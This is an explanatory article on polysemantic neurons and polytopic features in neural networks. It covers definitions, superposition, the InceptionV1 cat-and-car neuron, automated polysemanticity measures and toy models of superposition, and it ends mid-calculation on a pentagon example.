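# Polysemantic neurons and polytopic features: how neural networks share neurons between features and spread features over neurons

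## What polysemantic neurons and polytopic features are

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that helps represent several features of the input. A polytopic feature is a feature represented across several neurons. Researchers have used the term "polysemantic neuron" since the late 2010s, while "polytopic feature" dates from 2026. Both terms belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the numbers inside a neural network to explain how it produces its outputs.

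That work would be far easier if every neuron stood for one thing and every thing had its own neuron, because a researcher could then study a network one neuron at a time. Trained networks rarely work this way. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to both commas in lists and adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

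### Neurons, features and directions

An artificial neuron is a short calculation. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation, one number per input. For a whole layer of neurons the calculation is

a = σ(Wa′ + b),

where a′ holds the activations of the layer below, W the weights and b the biases, and σ is the fixed function, which acts on each number separately. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which lets positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with weights 1 and 1 and no bias computes relu(x + y) from the inputs x and y, so it outputs 5 for the pair (2, 3) and 0 for the pair (2, −3).

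*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, uses the word "neuron" only for the outputs of a function applied to each number separately, such as a ReLU. The individual axes of these outputs are meaningful, and researchers call them a privileged basis. Language models also have a residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. No operation on that list singles out any one entry, so an engineer could rotate its coordinate system, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get practically the same behaviour. Counting how many entries of the residual stream a feature occupies therefore reveals little about the network.

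"Feature" is harder to define. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, first defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, such as a dog, the colour red, or possibly something people have no word for. It then defines a feature as a structure in the network's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and that changes the related behaviour when someone manipulates it. In short, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents.

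The simplest picture of such a structure is a direction. The activations of a layer with three neurons form a list of three numbers, or a point in three-dimensional space. Each feature has its own list of three weights, its direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A feature with the direction (0, 1, 0) uses only the second neuron, while one with the direction (0.7, 0.7, 0) uses the first two equally. The usual way to recover a feature's strength is to multiply each neuron's activation by the corresponding component of the direction and add the products. Barez and colleagues treat this linear description as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, but it is good enough to state the definitions exactly.

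### Many meanings, many places

A polysemantic neuron has many meanings, and a polytopic feature is spread over many neurons. "Polysemantic" joins the Greek *poly*, many, to a word for meaning. Bleher (2026), a mathematician at Heidelberg, coined "polytopic" as its counterpart in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, from *poly* and *topos*, place. Bleher wanted a pair of words to show the symmetry between the two ideas, for a method that suppresses groups of neurons together and records which other neurons change with them. A neuron with only one meaning is monosemantic. A feature located in only one neuron has no established name, but it can be called a "single-neuron feature".

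Both ideas are older than the current terminology. In Hinton's (1986) classic account of distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many computing elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. Neuroscientists have separate terms for the two ideas. Population coding means that a group of nerve cells jointly represents a quantity, as researchers believe happens in the motor cortex, and mixed selectivity means that a single cell responds in several tasks.

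A narrower term than "distributed" is useful because people use that word for different things, as Olah (2023) points out in *Distributed Representations*. Suppose a network has one neuron for green and one for square, and represents a green square by activating both. Many writers would call this a distributed representation of the green square, but Olah calls it composition. The representation of the green square uses two neurons, but each feature sits in exactly one, so neither feature is polytopic.

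Polytopic features are also unrelated to polytopes, although the words look alike and polytopes often appear in the same literature. A ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary and is on at one side and off at the other. Together, the neurons cut the space into convex cells, and inside each cell the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant. These cells are the polytopes that Black and colleagues propose as units of analysis. Every ReLU network has them, whether its features occupy one neuron or hundreds.

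The group of neurons that act together when a given feature is present has no standard name either. "Neuron motif" is a convenient label, and two motifs overlap when they share a neuron. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), however, uses "motifs" for small geometric arrangements of features that recur in trained networks.

### Counting along rows and columns

The symmetry is easier to see in a table of three features against three neurons, where a 1 means that the neuron helps represent the feature.

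| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Meanings** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Each row shows which neurons a feature uses, and each column shows which features use a neuron. Features A and B are polytopic because each is spread over several neurons. Feature C uses only one neuron, but that neuron is polysemantic because B uses it too. Neuron 1 is monosemantic, although the one feature that uses it is polytopic.

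Both margins count the same 1s, so they must have the same total. In general,

number of features × mean places per feature = number of neurons × mean meanings per neuron.

Here both sides equal 3 × 5/3 = 5. The identity follows from counting the ones in the table, so it holds however the network works or was trained, but it still rules out many arrangements. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 features, each in 5 neurons. The table then contains 50,000 ones, and the average neuron has 50 meanings. If each feature were in only one neuron, the average would still be 10. For each neuron to have a single meaning while each feature stayed in 5 neurons, the layer would need either 50,000 neurons or only 200 features.

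So spreading features over more neurons makes neurons more polysemantic on average, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Whenever there are more features than neurons and every feature is represented by at least one neuron, some neuron must represent at least two features. The identity applies only to averages, so a layer in which a few neurons represent hundreds of features and the rest represent one each can have the same average as a layer in which features are shared evenly. Only the individual columns show the difference.

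### Each property without the other

The two properties can occur separately. The network with one neuron for green and one for square has neither, since each row and column contains a single 1.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a layer with polysemantic neurons and no polytopic features. Imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, with none of these 200 features using more than one neuron. When neuron 17 fires, the rest of the network can easily distinguish between its two features, because a text is normally either code or a romance, and the residual stream may already hold that information from earlier layers. The paper acknowledges that one could also count the general signal for "this is Python" as part of the Python feature, along with neuron 17, which would make the feature polytopic.

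In the reverse case, several neurons represent one feature and nothing else. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a single ReLU neuron cannot represent a quantity x that may be positive or negative. Two neurons can, if one computes relu(x) and the other computes relu(−x), since x = relu(x) − relu(−x). The feature x is then polytopic, although neither neuron is polysemantic.

To illustrate polysemantic neurons and polytopic features together, Olah borrows a code from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which neurons A and B together signal green, while D and E together signal square. Each neuron in this code responds to a few features. The colour half could be completed by having red activate B and C, and blue activate A and C. Each colour is then spread over two neurons, both of which also respond to another colour. Small networks learn similar arrangements when trained. In one series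 of experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), features correspond to sets of neurons, which in some conditions are pairs. A monosemantic neuron is the special case of a set with one member.

### How much counts as taking part

Real weights are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so deciding which neurons count as part of a feature requires a cutoff. For example, a feature with weights 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on four neurons is spread over all four at a cutoff of 0.05 and over two at 0.2. At 0.5 it becomes a single-neuron feature, even though the network hasn't changed. Any reported share of polytopic features or polysemantic neurons therefore needs to include the cutoff used.

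A graded measure avoids the cutoff. The participation ratio, which physicists use to express how many sites a wave occupies, is

PR = (Σw²)² / Σw⁴,

where the sums run over the feature's weights on all neurons. If a feature draws equally on k neurons and not at all on the others, the numerator is k²w⁴ and the denominator kw⁴, so the ratio is exactly k. Doubling all the weights leaves it unchanged. For the feature above, the squares sum to 0.99 and the fourth powers to about 0.68, which gives a ratio of 1.44: mostly one neuron, with some help from a second. Such gradations matter because "distributed" covers a wide range. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes features that use 2 to 5 neurons from those that use 10 to 20 per cent of a layer, and both from features with no alignment to neurons at all.

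The same formula, applied down a column, gives a graded number of meanings for a neuron, provided that all features have weights on a comparable scale. Participation ratios do not satisfy the counting identity unless all the nonzero weights are equal, so the arithmetic of 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons applies to counts above a cutoff and only roughly to these ratios.

Besides weights, activations and interventions can also provide evidence that a neuron takes part in a feature. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if its activation is large for inputs that contain each of two concepts, and intervening on that activation changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. The intervention requirement rules out neurons that are merely active alongside a feature, which would pass a test of correlation.

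### Overlap and superposition

Bleher says that two polytopic features are in superposition when they share neurons. Most of the literature, following *Toy Models of Superposition*, uses the word more strictly, to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Overlap is a better name for Bleher's wider condition, because two features can share neurons even in a layer with plenty of dimensions for both.

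The smallest example has two features and two neurons. Let the first feature have the direction (1, 1) and the second the direction (1, −1). On an input with strengths f₁ and f₂, the two activations are

h₁ = f₁ + f₂ and h₂ = f₁ − f₂.

Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. Each feature uses both neurons, with a participation ratio of 2, so both features are polytopic. But with only two features in two dimensions, no information is lost. Half the sum of the activations is f₁, and half their difference is f₂. The two directions are orthogonal (their dot product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0), so neither feature affects the readout of the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement as a 45° rotation of one in which each feature had its own neuron. Rotating back restores the original, and the paper does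 not count such a code as superposition, even though its neurons are polysemantic.

The arithmetic in this example assumes an activation function that lets negative values through, because h₂ is negative when f₂ exceeds f₁ and a ReLU would set it to zero. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, there is every reason to expect rotated features in the residual stream, where no axis has special status. They are more surprising after a function that acts on each neuron separately, because features that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and can interfere with one another's signals.

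If a third feature with the direction (1, 0) shares the same two neurons, the old readout for the first feature, half the sum of the activations, returns f₁ + f₃/2. The extra f₃/2 is a false signal, called interference. No other readout can remove interference for all inputs, because the third feature at strength 2 produces the same activations, (2, 0), as the first two features at strength 1 each. Representing three features with two neurons is superposition in the strict sense, and it works only if the combinations of features that cause such confusion are rare.

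The code with three colours lies between these two situations. Green, red and blue have the directions (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which are not at right angles, so a simple readout along the direction of green also picks up red. But with only three features in three dimensions, the strength of green can still be recovered exactly, by adding the activations of A and B, subtracting that of C and halving the result. The formal definition that Shi and colleagues adopt would count this as superposition, because it requires only that every feature's direction have a nonzero product with some other feature's and that one decoder recover all the features to a stated accuracy. The survey uses a separate measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension, to identify codes with more features than dimensions. Superposition in the strict sense is limited to such codes, so by that standard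 the colours merely overlap.

A quantity that *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* calls feature capacity helps to keep the two ideas apart. For feature i with direction wᵢ it is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. It equals 1 if a feature has a dimension to itself and falls as other features crowd in, and the capacities in a layer can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. The two rotated features each have a capacity of 1 and a participation ratio of 2. In the Python and romance layer it is the other way about, with a participation ratio of 1 and a capacity of ½ for every feature. With the third feature added to the rotated pair, the capacities become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.33, a total just under 2. Rotating the axes leaves capacity alone but can change the participation ratio at will.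 Capacity measures crowding, while the participation ratio measures alignment with neurons, and polysemantic neurons can come from either.

A polysemantic neuron does not by itself show that superposition caused it, as Barez and colleagues also caution. A researcher can establish that a neuron is polysemantic, or that a feature is polytopic, by studying only that neuron or feature. But superposition is a property of the whole layer, and proving it requires finding more features than the layer has dimensions.

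### The choice of features decides the verdict

All these labels depend on which features we choose. In the rotated example, suppose another analyst chooses the sum g₁ = f₁ + f₂ and the difference g₂ = f₁ − f₂ as the features. Then h₁ = g₁ and h₂ = g₂, so both neurons are monosemantic and both features are single-neuron features, although every number in the network is the same as before.

Bleher makes this point about his own test networks, concluding that "any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours." The networks sort points in a plane by the signs of their coordinates x and y. Relative to those signs, a neuron that computes relu(x) is monosemantic, and one that computes relu(x + y) is polysemantic because either coordinate can activate it. If we instead describe the plane by the diagonal coordinates x + y and x − y, the first neuron becomes polysemantic and the second monosemantic.

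Redrawing the list of features can also change both labels at once in more ordinary cases. Another of Thorpe's codes has one neuron for each coloured shape, so four colours and four shapes take sixteen neurons. If the features are "red square", "blue circle" and so on, there are sixteen of them, each in one monosemantic neuron. If the features are the four colours and the four shapes, each of the eight is spread over four neurons, each neuron has two meanings, and the identity still holds, with 8 × 4 = 16 × 2. Olah prefers the first description. He notes that a simple classifier trained on the activations would easily detect red, but he does not think the network has a feature for red.

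With natural data, it is often hard to decide when to count related meanings as one. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons has three meanings or one, depending on whether "cutlery" counts as a single meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls such a neuron faceted and uses "polysemantic" only for neurons whose triggers have no shared meaning, such as dice and poetry. The paper describes "shared meaning" as a subjective test for now. If Barez and colleagues are right that networks may use concepts humans have no description for, triggers that seem unrelated to people may still share a meaning.

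The labels are not always arbitrary. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, we can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines input features that vary independently and do not interact in the process that generates the data. An experimenter who generates the data can guarantee that the features meet these conditions. Nobody can guarantee this for a language model trained on ordinary text, so any judgment about whether one of its neurons is polysemantic is only as well supported as the list of features it relies on.

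## A vision neuron that responds to cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in the mixed4e layer of InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, learned to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed that the neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) listed its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and called it polysemantic.

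InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron with the same weights at every position in an image. Unit 55 therefore produces a grid of activations, one per position. Researchers usually treat the whole grid as one neuron.

### Photographs and synthetic images

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate it most. But the top few images can miss a whole category. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a neuron that responds to flowers, although none of its top nine images contains any. The top nine images for another neuron all show human faces, but that neuron also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion.

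Photographs also make it hard to tell what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. A neuron that is active for pictures of cars might be detecting the road underneath. To separate the two, researchers synthesise an image for the neuron. They start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, change all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeat. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. Without constraints such as randomly shifting the image between steps, the method produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph.

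One synthetic image usually shows only one of the things a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and rewards them for being different. For each image, the method computes a table G that records which neurons in a layer are active in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y),

where aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of neuron i at position (x, y) and the sum runs over all positions. The diversity term is then

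C = −Σ cos(Gₚ, G_q),

summed over all pairs of different images p and q. The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and falls as they diverge, so images that look alike lower C. The optimiser maximises C together with the neuron's activation. Since G adds up all positions, drawing the same cat a little further to the left would hardly change it.

The extra images can completely change the interpretation of a neuron. A single synthetic image for unit 143 in the layer mixed4a looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and showed mostly fur. The photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The images showed several kinds of balls for unit 9 in mixed5a, and cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55.

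The diversity term can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as stray eyes, or makes the images differ in unnatural ways. An odd object in one synthetic image is weak evidence that the neuron responds to that object, unless photographs of it also activate the neuron. The two methods work well together because photographs show what activates the neuron in ordinary use, while synthetic images show which parts matter.

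### A hidden common property?

The neuron might still be detecting something that cats and cars share. *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of sleekness. If 4e:55 detected sleekness, it should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the article, experiments of this kind on similar neurons found responses only to cats and cars.

The synthetic images provide more direct evidence about 4e:55. Olah and colleagues point out that the images contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. There would be no reason for whiskers to appear in an image optimised for sleekness. This makes it unlikely that the neuron responds to a property cats and cars share, but it can't rule out every such property, because someone has to think of a property before testing it.

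Reading the neuron's weights would strengthen the case. For curve detectors, which are simpler neurons in the same network, Olah and colleagues combine seven kinds of evidence, including responses to artificial curves at various angles, the weights from earlier neurons, the way later neurons use the output, and a version of the circuit with all the weights set by hand. For 4e:55 they rely on feature visualisation. If the neuron's responses to cats and cars turned out to come from entirely separate neurons in the layer below, it would be hard to argue that it detects one hidden property.

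Polysemantic neurons make this kind of reading difficult. Olah and colleagues explain that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can examine individually. *Feature Visualization* had already concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. It also reported that random directions in a layer often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons, so other directions were not an obvious replacement.

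### A car feature spread over dog neurons

*Zoom In* also describes the converse case, where one feature occupies several neurons. The layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. It combines features from earlier layers to detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, in particular dogs, instead of containing a better car detector.

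In a table with a row for each feature and a column for each neuron, the row for "car" has a single 1 in mixed4c and several in the next layer. Each 1 in the next layer is in a column that already has a 1 for a dog feature. So between the two layers, the car feature becomes polytopic and the dog neurons become polysemantic.

The network isolates cars in mixed4c before mixing them with dogs in later neurons, so the mixing isn't due to an inability to tell the two apart. Olah and colleagues infer that the mixing is useful to the network, and they attribute it to superposition, in which features share neurons to save space. A later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

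This is a single qualitative example. Olah and colleagues do not measure how evenly the dog neurons share the car feature, so we can't tell whether two of them carry most of it or twenty carry a little each. They also do not trace the car response of 4e:55, which is one layer further on, back to the car detector in mixed4c, so the two cases are separate observations of the two properties in the same network.

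### Faceted and polysemantic neurons

Many neurons respond to inputs that look different but are related, like the neuron for several kinds of balls. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* defines the terms, these neurons are faceted, like the cutlery neuron, and not polysemantic. *Zoom In* instead calls every neuron that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", and polysemantic neurons are the multifaceted neurons whose cases are unrelated.

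InceptionV1 builds faceted neurons to detect dog heads. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to either orientation. Formally, these neurons do much the same as 4e:55, because they respond if one thing or another is present. We call the dog neurons faceted because left-facing and right-facing dogs are both dogs, and 4e:55 polysemantic because cats and cars have little in common. We draw that distinction from our knowledge of animals and vehicles, not from the activations of a single neuron.

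Even for 4e:55, the number of meanings depends on how we group its triggers. Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts are three meanings if we count them separately, or two if cat faces and cat legs both count as "cat". Adding the foxes reported in 2017 brings the number back to three, unless we group them with the cats as furry animals.

Considering the network's task can make the judgment less subjective. A dog is the same breed whichever way it faces, so it makes sense for a classifier to treat the two orientations alike. The task gives no similar justification for treating a cat like a car. But this criterion leaves many cases unclear. ImageNet has separate labels for cats and foxes, although much of what distinguishes a cat from a car also distinguishes a fox from a car. The criterion is even harder to apply to a language model, which has to predict any kind of text.

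### Storing two features or computing a relation

Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that a neuron with two meanings may be computing something about how two features combine, not just holding both, as assumed so far. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might represent being fashionably late, while one that responds to "late" and "meeting" might represent a problem. On this view, separating the neuron into two features would lose what it computes.

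An experiment with four conditions could help distinguish between the two accounts: present neither feature, each feature alone, and both together. If the neuron's responses are r₀, r_A, r_B and r_AB, the interaction is

I = r_AB − r_A − r_B + r₀.

A neuron that gives 0, 2, 3 and 5 for neither feature, the first, the second and both has an interaction of zero, since its response to both is the sum of its separate responses. One that gives 0, 2, 3 and 9 has an interaction of 4 and responds to the combination itself. A nonzero interaction alone doesn't prove this, because a ReLU with a negative bias produces one even when it only adds up its inputs. For example, the neuron relu(a + b − 1) gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 when each feature is either 0 or 1. A convincing test would also change the neuron's activation and check whether the effect on the network's output depends on the combination.

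Claflin applied this design to a language model, OpenLLaMA-3B, but not to its individual neurons. He first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each a direction from a large learned set. He then trained another component to predict the autoencoder's error from combinations of these features. This reduced the error by 23.4 per cent on new data. Linear combinations accounted for 95.5 per cent of the reduction, and products of features, the part that could represent a relation, accounted for only 4.5 per cent.

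The four conditions were formal or informal text with emotional or neutral content. Changing the strength of one combination feature affected the model's word predictions in a way that depended on both formality and emotion (p = 0.027), while a control feature had no such effect. But this feature had responded most strongly to the four conditions out of 7,500 candidates, so the result shows that such features can exist and gives little evidence of how common they are.

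The objection is therefore reasonable, but there is no direct evidence yet that polysemantic neurons work this way. The objection also fits "late" and "party" better than it fits 4e:55. People often write about being late for a party, but a cat's face and the front of a car each activate 4e:55 on their own, and few photographs would make it useful for a network to compute something about the two together. Testing the neuron on pictures that contain a cat, a car, both or neither would settle the question more directly.

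### Counting the meanings of one neuron

Inspecting neurons by hand doesn't scale to networks with hundreds of thousands of them. In an early count for a small language model, Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. More recent methods automate the work by collecting inputs that strongly activate a neuron, sorting the material into clusters, and checking how different the clusters are. Depending on the method, the material is pieces of images, pieces of text, or sentences that a language model has written about the text.

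For image networks, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most. They pass each patch through CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, and obtain a list of 512 numbers per patch. The Polysemanticity Index combines three scores:

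- S, for separation, measures how cleanly the patches split into two to five clusters. For each patch, let a be the mean distance to its own cluster and b the mean distance to the nearest other one. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b), for whichever number of clusters makes it highest.
- Q measures how well the clusters match the labels of the photographs. It is 0 if knowing a patch's cluster reveals nothing about its label and 1 if clusters and labels correspond perfectly.
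- D measures how clearly each cluster can be named. CLIP compares the cluster's average with 1,602 short descriptions, and D is the gap in similarity between the best match and the runner-up, averaged over the clusters.

Any of these scores can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare each with 20 randomised versions. They calculate how many standard deviations, z, the score is above the random mean, then convert z to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 at chance and approaches 1 for strong results. The index is the product of the three converted scores. A neuron at chance on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125, while one that is two standard deviations above chance on each gets about 0.68. If one of those three scores drops to chance, the index falls to 0.39, so a high value requires all three kinds of evidence.

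Gupta and Kumar tested ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Real neurons scored higher than randomised ones in 98.7 per cent of comparisons in layer4, the last block of layers, and in 94.0 per cent in layer3, the block before it. Scores were also much higher in layer4, where the median was above the scores of three quarters of the neurons in layer3. One high-scoring neuron responded to column-like structures in 54 per cent of its top patches and to foliage in the rest. A neuron that responded consistently to dog faces scored lower.

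Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth, but the index could also rise because deeper layers respond to different kinds of features. The top neurons in layer3 tend to respond to textures such as fur and stripes, which occur in many classes of photographs, while those in layer4 respond to object parts such as wheels and wings. Two of the three scores depend on class labels and names, which fit objects better than textures. Layer3 neurons could therefore have as many meanings as layer4 neurons and still score lower.

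The randomisation for S is also problematic because it rotates all 50 patches together in the 512-dimensional space. Rotation preserves every distance, so the rotated patches should form the same clusters with the same score. As described, the comparison can't show whether the real clusters are better than chance, which makes the perfect separation reported for S in layer4 hard to interpret. D measures whether each cluster has a clear name, but not whether the names differ. Two clusters of dogs would score as well as a cluster of cats and a cluster of cars if their CLIP names were equally clear, so D can't distinguish a faceted neuron from a polysemantic one.

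The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produces a ranking that correlates at only about 0.42 with the original, and replacing the text half of CLIP produces D scores that correlate at about 0.21. Gupta and Kumar ran a causal test on ten high-scoring neurons. When they replaced the patch that most activated a neuron with another from the same cluster, the activation rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. When they used a patch from the neuron's other cluster, the activation fell. They read this as confirmation of the clusters, but it fits poorly with polysemanticity, because a neuron with two meanings should respond to both.

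*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for language models that does not rely on labels. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe what the strongest 20 excerpts in each cluster have in common. The more the five descriptions differ, the more polysemantic the neuron is. Earlier work had called one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but its descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

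To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten new texts for each one, then measure how often such a text activates the neuron more than a random text does. Guessing would give 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for an older method that writes only one description per neuron. But the best of five attempts has an advantage over a single attempt, and the mean of all five was just 0.65. If every description captured a real meaning of the neuron, the mean should be close to the best score. Some of the descriptions probably come from clusters that exist only because the method always makes five.

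The same problem is clearer in the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where the mean was 0.52, barely better than guessing. According to the preprint version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), descriptions of the same Llama neuron were often almost as different as randomly chosen descriptions of different neurons. Llama's neurons may be extremely polysemantic, or the descriptions may be wrong, and the similarity score looks the same in both cases. The preprint found no consistent trend with depth across its four models, in contrast to the result for ResNet-50. It examined about 60 units per model, some of them autoencoder features instead of neurons, and its comparison with human judgment used six cases rated by one co-author.

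*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. A language model first writes broad explanations of what activates a neuron. A second step splits these into sentences that each state one condition, and an algorithm clusters the sentences by meaning. Each cluster counts as one meaning. The method then rewrites the explanation for each cluster up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations on new text.

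Liu and colleagues analysed the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings each, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. Compared with a version of NeuronScope without the rewriting step, rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. This shows that rewriting helps, but it does not validate the counts of meanings.

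Those counts depend on how a language model phrases its explanations, and NeuronScope can split one meaning into several or drop another. For one Llama neuron, it found three meanings: the word "Rolla", the names of towns associated with notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each meaning is contained in the next. An older method described the same neuron with a single idea, American cities that often appear near the name of a university. NeuronScope gave another neuron six meanings that all concern programming code, including plus signs, comment symbols and unfinished snippets. The first draft for that neuron also mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", possibly the least related trigger, but the final list omitted them.

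All three methods can pick out neurons worth examining more closely, but none yet gives a reliable count of a neuron's meanings. Each method starts with a neuron and identifies what activates it, so it measures polysemanticity but not how many neurons a feature is spread over. Applied to the layer after mixed4c, the Polysemanticity Index might find a cluster of cars among the top patches of several dog neurons, but it would score each neuron separately and not show that they share one car feature. If each neuron's car response were too weak for car patches to reach its top 50, the index would miss the feature entirely. To find polytopic features, researchers need to start with a feature and search across the layer, as they have done with probes in language models.

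## Toy models of superposition: when features share neurons

In a toy model, researchers know the features from the start because they make them up. They generate data from these features and train a network small enough for a person to inspect every weight. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, is the best-known study of this kind. Its first experiments show when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and its later ones show how this affects individual neurons.

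### Compressing a list of features

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and it reads each feature back by multiplying h by that feature's direction. The bias b then shifts each output before the ReLU. Training minimises the loss

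L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i costs. The set-up reflects three assumptions about natural data: most features are absent most of the time, there are more useful features than neurons, and some features matter more than others. A detector for floppy ears, for example, is very useful to a classifier that has to distinguish breeds of dog.

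One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. Without a ReLU, the network represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present, but represented more features as they became sparser. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs with opposite directions, while the most important kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, no feature had a dimension to itself.

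The ReLU makes this possible because it changes the cost of overlap. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss has two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first part of the loss falls as the network represents more features well. The second is the interference that feature i causes in the readout of feature j. Without the ReLU, the second part penalises positive and negative overlap equally, and representing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss. With the ReLU, negative overlap adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active.

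In the smallest case, two features share one dimension with weights 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are active. Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit of sharing for features that are either 0 or 1 and active with probability p. Storing one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both gives 2p², because both readouts fail when both features are active. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02.

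They also show that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A researcher who measures a layer with a linear probe could therefore underestimate how well the network can recover a feature.

### Five features in two dimensions

The same change occurs when the network has to fit five features into two dimensions. If the features are always present, it represents the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

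We can calculate the interference in a regular pentagon by hand. Suppose each direction has length 1. The dot product of two directions is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the others. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readouts before the bias and the ReLU are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

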